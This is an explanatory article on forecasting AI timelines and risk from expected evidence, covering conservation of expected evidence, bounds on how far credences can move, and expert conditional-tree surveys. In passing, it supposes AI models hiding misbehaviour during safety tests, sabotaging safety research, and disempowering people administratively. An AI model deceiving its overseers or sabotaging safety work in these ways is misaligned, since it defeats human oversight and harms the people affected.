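# Forecasting AI timelines and risk from expected evidence and expected reactions

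## The idea and its vocabulary

Forecasting from expected evidence is a way of setting a probability about the future of AI. A forecaster lists observations that may come by certain dates, predicts what they would believe after each, and checks that their current probability agrees with those predictions. The usual subjects are *timelines*, meaning probability distributions over when AI will reach some level of capability, and *risk estimates*, meaning probabilities that AI will cause a stated catastrophe such as human extinction. Many people call a risk estimate their p(doom).

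Suppose someone who follows AI research puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 2%. She also thinks it 80% likely that, within three years, AI systems will be able to run a research laboratory without supervision. She admits that meeting such a system would frighten her.

These statements are consistent if she would feel afraid but still put the risk at 2%, since people fear many things they think very unlikely. But if she means that she would then put the risk at 20%, her estimate today is too low. She expects to be in that position with a probability of 80%, so even if the risk were zero in every future without such a system, her estimate today should be at least 80% of 20%, or 16%.

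Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working on AI risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy, described the general pattern in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk*. People try a new AI system and become more worried. Carlsmith saw no problem with this if the progress had surprised them, but if they had expected it, he thought they could have taken it into account earlier. He urged people with very low risk estimates to consider how they will feel "conditional on various forms of AI progress".

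### The steps

Written out in full, the method has five steps:

1. List observations that could come by a given date, in words precise enough that people can agree afterwards whether each one happened.
2. Give each observation a probability.
3. State the credence you would hold if it happened, and the credence you would hold if the date passed without it.
4. Multiply each of those credences by the probability of ending up there, and add the results.
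5. Compare the total with the credence you hold now. If they differ, revise whichever part is wrong.

A *credence* is the probability a person assigns to a claim. The listed observations are the *expected evidence*, and the credences in step 3 are *stated reactions*. The total should match today's credence because a person who reasons well cannot expect their credence to rise or fall on average. This rule of probability theory is called *conservation of expected evidence*. A forecaster checks each observation separately. To average over several at once, the forecaster has to list their combinations, since two of them may occur together.

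The three numbers conflict, but the arithmetic does not show which one is wrong. The woman in the example could raise her 2%. She could decide that 80% was too high, though to keep both the 2% and the 20% she would have to cut it to 10% or less. Or she could decide that moving to 20% would be an overreaction. If she keeps the 2% and the 80%, meeting such a system can raise her credence to at most 2.5%, an increase of half a percentage point. She might instead settle on 10% if the systems appear and 2% if they do not, in which case her credence today should be 8.4%. Another person could start with the same three numbers and reasonably revise a different one.

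### Conditional probability, odds and likelihood ratios

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives two examples. It reports one round of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Someone who accepted both numbers, thought the two scenarios equally likely and ruled out anything in between would now have to put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 6%.

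An *update* is a change in credence after new evidence or further thought. For updates on evidence it helps to work in odds, which set the probability that a claim is true against the probability that it is false. A credence of 2% is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

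new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

To get from 2% to 20%, the woman in the example has to move from odds of 1:49 to 1:4, which takes a likelihood ratio of 12.25. So she would have to think unsupervised AI laboratories about twelve times as probable in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one. If they are certain to appear in the world headed for catastrophe, their probability in the safe world is 1/12.25, or about 8%. Since she gives the safe world a 98% probability, her overall probability of seeing such laboratories should be about 10%, not the 80% she stated.

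This is the same ceiling as before, but the odds version makes the problem easier to see. She expects very capable AI whether or not things go badly, so observing it cannot give her much evidence about whether they will.

### Stated and actual reactions

A stated reaction is a forecaster's prediction of how they would respond to an observation, and it can be wrong. The *actual reaction* is the credence the forecaster holds after the observation.

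In the Future of Life Institute interview, Carlsmith imagined a future model, "GPT-7", that could solve Millennium Prize Problems, the mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. He asked what a sceptic should make of this possibility. If the sceptic gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance, and would move to a risk estimate of 1 in 100 on seeing it, their estimate today cannot be lower than 1 in 100,000.

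Two years later, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. This had happened by 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. Two groups that maintain proof-checking software and its library of mathematics certified the proof the next day, according to *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026).

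People who had thought about such an event beforehand responded to it in different ways. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky said this was the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and that a week earlier forecasters still expected it in 2035. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) presents that reading and an opposing one, that the ability may not carry over far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding.

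Someone who wrote "1%" in 2023 may no longer think the number is right. The short description "AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem" left out that the proof would run to 17 million lines, that software could check every line, and that a professional mathematician would point the model towards a promising approach. A reader could find some of these details reassuring and others worrying.

Timelines offer examples on a smaller scale. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the software tasks, in hours of human work, that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the forecasters behind it wrote that they would update towards "much shorter timelines" if this trend proved very obviously faster than exponential. This stated reaction has a direction but no number, so it can't be used in a weighted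 average. The post itself records an actual reaction. In three months, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

### Trends, surveys and commitments

Much AI forecasting extends a measured trend, which can give the probability of an observation but not the reaction to it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a LEAP survey round that opened on 20 April 2026, when the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A forecaster can use that figure to estimate the probability of 3 hours by December, or 8 hours by 2028,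 but must judge separately how worried to be at 8 hours. Forecasts taken from surveys can also become outdated quickly. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

More elaborate models have the same limit. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) combines three ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, with weights that each author chooses. The output is a date, so a reader still has to decide what the automated coder's arrival would imply about risk.

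A survey reports what other people believe. In the same LEAP round, the median expert date for artificial general intelligence was 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, assuming that they ever do so before 2100. A forecaster might well start from that date, but it does not show what would change the experts' minds. Surveys come much closer to the method when they ask conditional questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028, then said how their estimates would change if language models reached certain capabilities.

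*If-then commitments* resemble stated reactions because both start from an event that has not happened yet. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a form in which a developer or government commits itself to having particular safeguards in place if an AI model gains a particular capability. Such a commitment is about what someone will do, while a stated reaction is about what someone will believe, and either can exist without the other. A company may promise to pause at some threshold while thinking the danger remote, because the promise is an easy precaution or because a regulator wants it. A person may expect to become very alarmed and have no plan at all.

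Commitments and stated reactions also fail differently. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines that companies had committed in 2020 to pause AI development if models showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have since done this, or nearly, and that companies should now act as if they had made that commitment. The argument makes sense for a promise, which is meant to bind people even when keeping it is inconvenient. A stated reaction doesn't bind anyone. If a forecaster said certain evidence would move her estimate to 20%, but she sees that evidence and thinks 5%, she has predicted her own reaction poorly or learned something she did not foresee, but she has not broken a promise.

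### Where the method came from

Several people developed the parts of the method over several years. The practice of writing concrete, dated futures owes much to AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) announced a two-day online event for that June, which he organised with the researcher Katja Grace. Participants would write plausible future histories, criticise the implausible parts of each other's and revise their own. According to AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), one purpose was to check that abstract views about AI have plausible concrete versions.

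In Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo recalls that some people at the workshop wrote dated timelines for the exercise, while others wrote short stories about a day in somebody's life. He thinks his contribution grew into *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast he published in 2021. Going year by year made him ask what chatbots would say once the public began asking about their feelings, which he says he would not otherwise have considered. The timelines and stories described possible observations, but the workshop plan did not require anyone to say what they would believe after making them.

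Carlsmith's 2023 essay on predictable updating, which drew on long discussions with Grace, focused on the reaction. In it, he also asked how far to trust a gut feeling that arises only when the technology is present. He discussed the essay in an interview that the Future of Life Institute published on 22 June 2023, where he also defended writing vignettes. He granted that any detailed future is very unlikely to happen, but said the detail reminds people that there are real observations they could one day make.

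A later event, described in *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*, combined the two halves. Participants wrote a five-stage path to artificial superintelligence and then swapped scenarios. Each asked what their own median date for superintelligence would be if they had watched the other person's scenario come true up to a given stage. Nearly all of the 23 people who returned the feedback form found the day worthwhile, though they generally valued the writing more than the discussion that these questions guided. Another group reran the workshop without estimating the probability of superintelligence or doom by the end of each other's scenarios, and thought the change improved it. This is weak evidence that stating reactions to someone else's scenario is the less rewarding part of the exercise, or at least the harder part to run well.

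The Forecasting Research Institute had meanwhile developed a similar procedure through its study of forecasting tournaments. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, between May 2022 and October 2023. They asked each for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for plausible events that would significantly change that probability. The team turned the answers into 75 questions with written rules for resolving them. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and said how their view of the risk would change if it did or did not occur. The earliest questions resolve in 2030, and the team proposed checking then whether the forecasters update as they had expected to.

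## How today's probability limits tomorrow's

A forecaster's planned credences can be inconsistent with their credence today, even before any of the listed observations happens. A short calculation shows which sets of later credences are consistent with today's.

### Conservation of expected evidence

Let H be a claim, for instance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and let E be an observation that may or may not come. If H is true, it is true either together with E or without it, so

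P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

Write P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. By definition, P(H and E) equals P(H | E) × P(E), and the same goes for "not E". Substituting gives the law of total probability:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

If a person updates by Bayes' rule, the right side of the equation is the weighted average that the method compares with today's credence. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) derived the equation this way and gave the rule its name. The law of total expectation is a more general version that covers any number of possible observations.

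Yudkowsky applied the rule to the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. The accusers took a wicked life as proof that a woman was a witch, and a virtuous life as proof too, since witches were supposed to be good at pretending. The two observations cannot both raise the probability of guilt, because the probability beforehand is a weighted average of the two possible later ones and cannot be lower than both. Someone makes the same mistake if they become more worried when an AI model misbehaves in a safety test, and also when it behaves well because it might be hiding something. If misbehaviour raises their probability of danger, good behaviour has to lower it, even if only slightly.

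Subtracting today's credence from both sides gives a form that is easier to use:

P(E) × (change in credence if E) + P(not E) × (change in credence if not E) = 0

If a forecaster thinks she is 90% likely to observe something, then not observing it must shift her forecast nine times as far as observing it would, in the opposite direction.

Demski (2019), in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, points out that "not E" covers every case in which the forecaster doesn't observe E, which is broader than observing the opposite. His example is a test for being awake. When he looks around and carefully considers whether he is dreaming, he concludes that he is awake, and he is nearly always right. The test almost never gives the answer "dreaming", because he doesn't think to run it when he is asleep, but it is still a good test. Similarly, if a forecaster lists the observation "an AI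 company publishes evidence that its model sabotaged safety research", "not E" includes every future without such a publication, even those in which the sabotage happened and nobody noticed.

### The GPT-6 example

Carlsmith's 2023 essay works through a case with numbers. GPT-6 was then a hypothetical future model. Suppose someone thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they would put the probability of doom, meaning an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, at 50%. If it isn't, they would put it at 10%. Their credence today should then be

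0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

If a forecaster's probability has an 80% chance of rising by 8 percentage points and a 20% chance of falling by 32, the expected change is zero, because 0.8 × 8 and 0.2 × 32 both equal 6.4.

Carlsmith used the example to show how people go wrong. Asked today, the same person might say 10% without thinking about GPT-6. Or they might think about it only in the abstract and write down 20% if GPT-6 is scary smart and 10% otherwise, which makes 18% overall. Those numbers are consistent with one another, but the person has still gone wrong if they would in fact jump to 50% when they meet the model.

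A bet shows what this would cost them. Suppose the person agrees now to sell a ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, and the ticket pays $100 in the event of doom. (Carlsmith sets aside the problem of collecting the payout.) At a credence of 20%, the ticket is worth $20, so the sale looks like a $10 profit. When the model arrives and their credence rises to 50%, they have to sell the ticket for $30 even though they now value it at $50.

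### Updates in a predictable direction

The person at 42% is 80% sure of becoming more worried. That can be reasonable, though many people would say that anyone who expects to become more worried should be more worried already. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure that Trump has won an election and is about to open the newspaper that will settle it. She is 99% sure that her credence will rise by one percentage point, but there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99. If she moved to 100% now, she would be ignoring the small chance that she is wrong.

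Her credence is a *martingale*, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. Sheffield's *Martingales and risk neutral probability* describes the idea using an asset's price: "Given all I know today, expected price tomorrow is the price today." A random walk that is equally likely to go up or down by the same amount is a martingale, but so are many sequences that usually move one way.

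Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argues that such drift is normal. In January 2022 the forecasting platform Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. A forecaster at 60% presumably thinks that most of what she knows favours Macron, so she should expect the next thing she learns to favour him too. If it does, her forecast might rise to 63%. If it doesn't, she will be more surprised, and her forecast might fall to 54%. Her expected forecast stays at 60% if the favourable news is twice as likely as the unfavourable news. Lewis also reasons that her forecast has a 60% chance of finishing at 100% and a 40% chance of finishing at zero, so he expects the steps in between to go up more often than down as well.

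Lewis therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky. In a Facebook post that Lewis quotes, Yudkowsky complained of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", unlike a sane person, whose beliefs would follow a random walk. Lewis replies that a symmetric random walk is the special case, found mainly when a forecaster is near 50%. He grants that steady movement can also come from being slow to react. To tell the difference, he would check, across many questions, whether events given 80% happen about 80% of the time, and whether a person's later forecasts are more underconfident than their first ones.

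A forecaster therefore also earns little credit merely because the crowd moved towards her. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the consensus is 90% and well calibrated, and an overconfident forecaster who says 99% on each. Nine of the events happen, and on those nine the consensus rises towards her, so she seems to have been ahead of everyone else. But her Brier score, which measures error, is 0.196, higher than the consensus's 0.180. People who had a high p(doom) before others became more worried face the same difficulty in claiming that they were better forecasters.

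### The river and the car trip

Lewis's drift has exceptions, and Katja Grace suggested two to Carlsmith. In the first, you are in a boat on a river, and you think it 80% likely that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign one mile ahead will say so. If there is one, you think it 10% likely to be big enough to kill you, so your credence that you will die is 8%. But you are 80% sure that in a mile you will see no sign and your credence will rise to 10%. You therefore expect to become more confident that you will die, even though you think you probably won't.

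A weaker claim than Lewis's tendency holds in every case. If you average your later credence over only those futures in which a claim is false, the average is never higher than your credence today. This is because the claim is true more often in futures where your credence rises, and the average leaves out the cases where it is true. In the river example, you survive in 92% of futures. These consist of the 72% in which there is a small waterfall and your credence rose to 10%, and the 20% in which there was a sign and it fell to zero. Your average credence over the futures you survive is 7.8%, a little below the 8% you started with, even though you became more worried in most of them.

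Grace's other example is a long car trip planned for 3 p.m., with a 10% chance of being cancelled. As 3 p.m. approaches and the trip is still on, the probability you assign to having a car accident today should rise a little. Once you are driving, it should gradually fall as less of the journey remains.

Carlsmith thinks some reasonable views about AI have this form. For example, a person may think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably arrive by 2070, that the risk from it is small, and that good evidence about the risk will be hard to get beforehand. She should expect to worry more as AGI approaches, and less once it turns out to be harmless.

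This works only if she can't tell a big waterfall from a small one while still upstream. If early AI systems give useful evidence about whether later ones will be dangerous, and the danger is in fact small, she should expect some reassurance along the way. The predictable rise in her probability is also limited, to two percentage points in the boat example. If she sees no sign and jumps to 50%, either she has learned something about the size of the waterfall or her earlier 10% was wrong.

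### How far a credence can rise

Suppose your credence today is p, and there is a probability q that on some fixed later date you will hold at least x times p. Those futures alone contribute at least q × x × p to the average of your later credences. The other futures contribute zero or more, since no credence is negative. The average has to be p, so

q × x × p ≤ p, and therefore q ≤ 1/x

By Markov's inequality, someone who assigns an event a 1% probability today can see at most a 50% chance that they will assign it 2% or more on 1 January 2030, and at most a 10% chance that they will assign it 10% or more.

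The same limit applies to the whole future, which matters because a credence could reach 10% in 2028 and fall back before 2030. Let q now be the chance that your credence reaches x times p at any time. When it first does, you think the claim is at least x × p likely, given everything you know by then. So the chance that your credence gets there and the claim is also true is at least q × x × p. That can't exceed p, the chance that the claim is true, so q is again at most 1/x. Mathematicians call this the maximal inequality and associate it with Joseph Doob and Jean Ville.

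The limit matters most for people with extreme views. Carlsmith uses the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate that the probability of AI doom is 0.00002%, or one in five million. (Thorstad has since called this figure too generous, and doubts that estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense.) A person with this estimate has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reaching 0.2%, and at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%. If they also think GPT-6 is more likely than not to be as impressive as the trend suggests, seeing such a model can at most double their estimate. The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone who puts doom at 99.99% puts survival at 0.01%, and there is at most a 1% chance that they will ever raise that a hundredfold, to 1%. They should therefore be at least 99% sure that their probability of doom will never drop to 99%.

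The chance that a credence will halve has no such limit. Someone at 10% can be 90% sure of falling to 5%, if they would rise to 55% in the remaining cases.

In practice, the chance that a credence rises x-fold is usually below 1/x, because it reaches that limit only if the credence falls to zero in every other future. If someone's credence is 2% today and they are sure it will still be at least 1% in 2030, the chance that it will be 20% or more then is at most (2 − 1)/(20 − 1), or about 5%, compared with 10% under the simple limit.

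The same mathematics helps in judging people who were once very worried about something that never happened. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts*, calculated how often this happens to a forecaster who makes no mistakes. If credence moves smoothly, without jumps, until the truth is known, it reaches a higher level x with a probability of exactly p/x. A share 1 − x of those cases end without the event. Dividing by 1 − p, the probability that the event does not happen, gives

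P(credence reaches x | no event) = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)/x

A forecaster who initially gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance therefore has an 11% chance of reaching 50% at some point even if no catastrophe occurs. If the credence can jump, the formula gives an upper limit. By the same reasoning, the losing side will have had a 90% chance of winning at some point in about one sports match in nine, as long as neither side started above 90%. ESPN's live forecasts came close to this benchmark in American football but reached extremes too often in basketball.

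### How much a credence should move about

Carlsmith says that he and many others feel more concerned about AI on some days than on others. Good reasoning allows some of this, but repeated swings soon become improbable.

If your credence in a claim is 20%, the chance that it ever reaches 30% is at most 20/30, or two thirds. From 30%, the chance that it falls back to 20% is at most 70/80, or seven eighths, since your credence that the claim is false would have to rise from 70% to 80%. A full swing up and down therefore has a probability of at most 7/12, and ten in a row have a probability of at most (7/12)¹⁰, just under 0.5%. If you expect to alternate between 20% and 30% every few weeks for the next year, your expectations are inconsistent.

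In *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, Aldous (2013) proves a related limit by imagining a trader who buys a contract on an event whenever its price reaches an upper level and sells if it falls to a lower one. At fair prices the trader's expected profit is zero, so the losses from falls must, on average, equal the gains when the event happens. A claim that starts at 20% will therefore rise to 30% and fall back to 20% at most 1.4 times on average. Aldous compared the theory with betting prices for the 2012 Republican presidential nomination. The candidates' prices fell from 20 to 10 a total of seven times, and the theory predicted eight.

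In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) square every change in a probability and add up the squares. If the updating continues until the truth is known, the expected total is p × (1 − p), where p is the starting probability.

To see why, call q × (1 − q) the uncertainty of a credence q. It is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and it is zero at 0% and 100%. Let q′ be the next credence, and let E stand for the expected value. Since E[q′] = q,

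E[(q′ − q)²] = E[q′²] − q² = q(1 − q) − E[q′(1 − q′)]

At each step, the expected squared change in the probability equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty falls from p(1 − p) to zero over the whole process, so the squared changes add up to p(1 − p) on average.

In Augenblick and Rabin's example, a person watches two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will be heads. Her credence starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, her credence drops to 0%, and the squared change is 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, and the squared changes add up to 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average total is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

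Thomas Kwa applied this mathematics to AI doom in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*. If every change is one percentage point, its square is 0.0001, so someone who starts at 50% needs 0.25/0.0001 = 2,500 changes, on average, to reach certainty. If the evidence about whether humanity survives arrives evenly over ten years, that is four or five changes a week. Someone who starts at 20% needs an average of 1,600 changes, and someone who starts at 1% needs 99. Kwa expected real forecasters to make fewer changes, since a few large events would account for much of the movement. But he thought an ideal market price for AI doom would move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks.

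Several commenters objected to treating belief as a random walk with equal steps. One of them, Lawrence, pointed out that the averages can be misleading. From 1%, half of cases end after a single step down to zero, and the average of 99 steps comes from a small number of very long sequences. Larger steps also greatly reduce the average, so a person at 50% who moves ten points at a time needs only 25 steps on average.

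Lawrence also described an extreme case in which doom has a 50% probability, spread evenly over the next ten years, and would come without warning. Your credence then falls by about a tenth of a percentage point in a typical week. It moves by more than a point only if doom arrives, so the expected number of such moves in ten years is one half. The expected sum of the squared changes is still 0.25, but almost all of it comes from that one large move.

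In a later joint statement, Kwa and Lawrence agreed that only some models imply a one-point change in most weeks, and that the no-warning case almost never applies to a sufficiently smart forecaster. They also advised against trying to make weekly changes for their own sake. Kwa added that small changes can be common even when evidence comes in bursts. For example, the S&P 500 share index often moves by 1% in a week, but by 10% only a couple of times a decade.

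The mathematics fixes the expected total but not how it is divided between small and large changes. So Kwa's conclusion holds for a forecaster who expects most evidence about AI risk to come gradually, but someone who expects little evidence until a sudden disaster can reasonably keep almost the same probability for years.

The total also gives a rough check on people who often change their minds. One commenter noticed his probability of doom moving by five points every one to three weeks. If someone did this every two weeks for ten years, the squared changes would add up to 260 × 0.0025 = 0.65, while the expected total is at most 0.25. This is suspicious but not conclusive, because for a person who starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin's simplest test rejects the hypothesis of good reasoning, with 95% confidence, only if the total is above 5. A refined version lowers the cutoff to 2.69.

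### Why median dates drift

Forecasters usually summarise a timeline by its median, the date by which they think arrival is 50% likely. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* also reports a modal year, the year its authors think arrival is most likely. Neither number is a martingale, so a forecaster can expect it to move in a known direction on average.

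Suppose some kind of AI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, if it has not arrived already. This simplifies Tom Davidson's model of AGI, which Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains. Davidson treats each calendar year as a trial at building AGI, with a constant but unknown chance of success.

If the chance of the AI arriving is fixed at 10% a year, the probability that it has still not arrived after t years is 0.9ᵗ. This falls to one half after 6.6 years, which is the median. If a year passes without the AI arriving, the median is still 6.6 years away, so the median date is now a year later. The forecaster could have predicted this change with 90% confidence.

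If an AI that has not yet arrived has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it arrives within ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65.1%. After a year without arrival, only nine years are left, and the chance of arrival by the same date falls to 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61.3%. If the AI arrives in the first year, the chance rises to 100%. The average of 61.3% and 100%, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is still 65.1%.

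| Forecast | Today | After a quiet year (90% likely) | After an arrival (10% likely) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within ten years of today | 65.1% | 61.3% | 100% | 65.1% |
| Mean arrival, in years from today | 9.5 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Median arrival, in years from today | 6.6 | 7.6 | 0.5 | 6.9 |

The mean date is a martingale too, but the median is expected to move later by about 0.3 years.

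The falling probability does not break the rule, because a year without the event is itself an observation. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction curves* (2022) makes this point about forecasts that change only because time passes. Lewis gives the death of a head of state and the outbreak of a war as examples. Forecasters regularly and correctly lower their probabilities on such questions a little as the deadline approaches.

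If the yearly chance is unknown, as in Davidson's model, a quiet year also suggests that the chance is lower than the forecaster thought. Suppose she gives equal credence to a yearly chance of 5% and one of 15%. Her median today is 7.2 years away. After a quiet year she gives slightly more credence to 5%, and her median is then 7.5 years away, which is about a year and a quarter later than the date she first forecast.

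A median that keeps slipping is weak evidence of bad forecasting. If the chance of arrival is a constant 10% a year, there is a 35% probability that ten years will pass without an arrival, and throughout that time the forecaster will correctly say that the median is 6.6 years away. She would be wrong to keep giving a 65% chance of arrival by the original ten-year deadline as it approached.

Forecasts also change with news about AI, which can outweigh the effect of time passing. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder moved earlier by more than a year, even though the passing of time alone would have tended to push it later.

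Swings in a forecaster's mean date are harder to judge than swings in a probability. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a change of 0.3 is large for anyone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no sequence of expected values is improbable in itself, however erratic, because the possible outcomes might span an enormous range. Someone who moves her mean date for AGI from 2040 to 2070 and back may be reasoning well if she takes very distant dates seriously. We would need to know the variance of her distribution to judge her.

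### What the rule assumes

All these results assume that a person's credences are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, and that she updates by Bayes' rule. Few people have credences as complete as this requires. Carlsmith imagines someone pressed to give the probability that the next US president will be a potato. She says one in 10⁵⁰, and a moment later changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. By the limit on growth, she should have thought such a change almost impossible, yet she has received no astonishing evidence. She never had a precise credence about potatoes, let alone expectations about how it might change.

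For the same reason, Carlsmith advises against staying near an old estimate just to look consistent. If you chose the old number carelessly, you may never have planned how you would react to new evidence. The rule also applies only to credences you would reach by updating properly. Whether you should adopt the credence you actually expect to hold later is a separate question, which philosophers discuss as the reflection principle.

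Another assumption is that the person forgets nothing. Suppose a forecaster at 20% reads a report that moves her to 30%, but she knows that she will forget it within a month and drift back to 20%. While she is at 30%, her expected future credence is 20%, so her credence is no longer a martingale. Augenblick and Rabin find that people who give too little weight to what they already knew change their beliefs too much relative to the certainty they gain. Grace suggested a similar explanation for daily swings in p(doom): a person may be able to keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, and that part changes from day to day.

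The last assumption is that the possible observations are known in advance. Aldous notes that the conditional probabilities of any event form a martingale as information accumulates, which is easy to prove. But the theorem applies to someone who has first listed every relevant event that might happen and assigned a probability to every combination of them. People don't form opinions about elections or AI this way. Aldous therefore treats the claim that betting market prices behave like a martingale as a hypothesis to check against data.

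Forecasters can make any list logically complete by adding "none of the above". In the GPT-6 example, that option is "not scary smart", which covers a disappointing model, a cancelled one, and a war that stops AI development. A forecaster who writes 10% next to it has to average over every possibility it covers, including ones she hasn't thought of. If one of those happens, the 10% may be a poor guide to what she should then believe.

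## Choosing which observations to watch for

A forecaster could list thousands of possible observations, but she would learn very little from most of them. An observation is useful if it could happen by the date she has set, she doesn't already know whether it will, and it is much more probable on one view of AI than on another.

Suppose she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and watches for events that are certain to happen if the catastrophe is coming. This is a favourable case because the absence of such an event would rule the catastrophe out, but she learns little if she was almost sure to see the event anyway. The last column of the table gives the share of her uncertainty that finding out whether the event happens removes on average, using a measure explained below.

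| Probability of the event | Credence if it happens | Credence if it does not | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10.1% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 10.5% | 0% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 20% | 0% | 23% |
| 20% | 50% | 0% | 57% |

The 99% event would be very informative if it failed to happen, but she expects that only one time in a hundred.

An observation with an uncertain outcome may still be a poor one to watch for, because learning the outcome may change risk estimates only slightly. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has bet Mitchell Kapor that before 2030 a computer will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which it must convince human judges in two-hour text interviews that it is a person. In the conditional trees study by McCaslin and colleagues, superforecasters gave this a 43% chance and AI experts 57%. But if Kurzweil won, the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk would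 rise by only a tenth on average, and the experts' would fall by a fifth.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

A *conditional tree* is a diagram that links an outcome to earlier events and shows how much each event would change the outcome's probability. In this study, the outcome was extinction by 2100, which the team defined as a world population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause.

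Each of the 24 interviews lasted about an hour. After giving a first estimate of the risk, the interviewee thought of events that would raise that estimate a lot and were each at least 10% likely by an early date such as 2030. They chose the best one, added detail and gave the probability of extinction if that event happened. They then did the same for later dates, often 2050 and 2070. The team offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

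The team had recruited the 21 experts through referrals, and 13 of them put the risk of extinction above 10%. So the resulting questions mostly reflect what people worried about extinction would watch for.

Turning these ideas into precise questions could change their meaning. One expert imagined AI locking many people out of some important part of administrative life, followed by an inadequate response. The finished question, "administrative disempowerment", is whether AI systems will do at least one of five things by 2030. These include keeping 1% of a country's people from a non-trivial part of their money for a year and stopping 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from voting in a national election. The question no longer includes the inadequate response.

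Eight superforecasters first rated the questions, spending about a minute on each, and five stand-ins for the worried experts ranked the ones they thought best. The team used these answers to choose 11 questions for a longer survey and added two popular questions from forecasting platforms. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13. Eleven experts each answered a random subset of the questions, so each question had only four to six expert ratings. A later survey gave the superforecasters two more questions from the interviews and eight more from platforms.

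### Calculating the value of information

*Value of information* measures how far the answer to one question is expected to move a forecast on another. Let U be the outcome, here extinction, and let c be the event in the question. McCaslin and colleagues calculate

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U | not c), P(U))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. When a credence in a yes-or-no outcome moves from p to q, it equals

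KL(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

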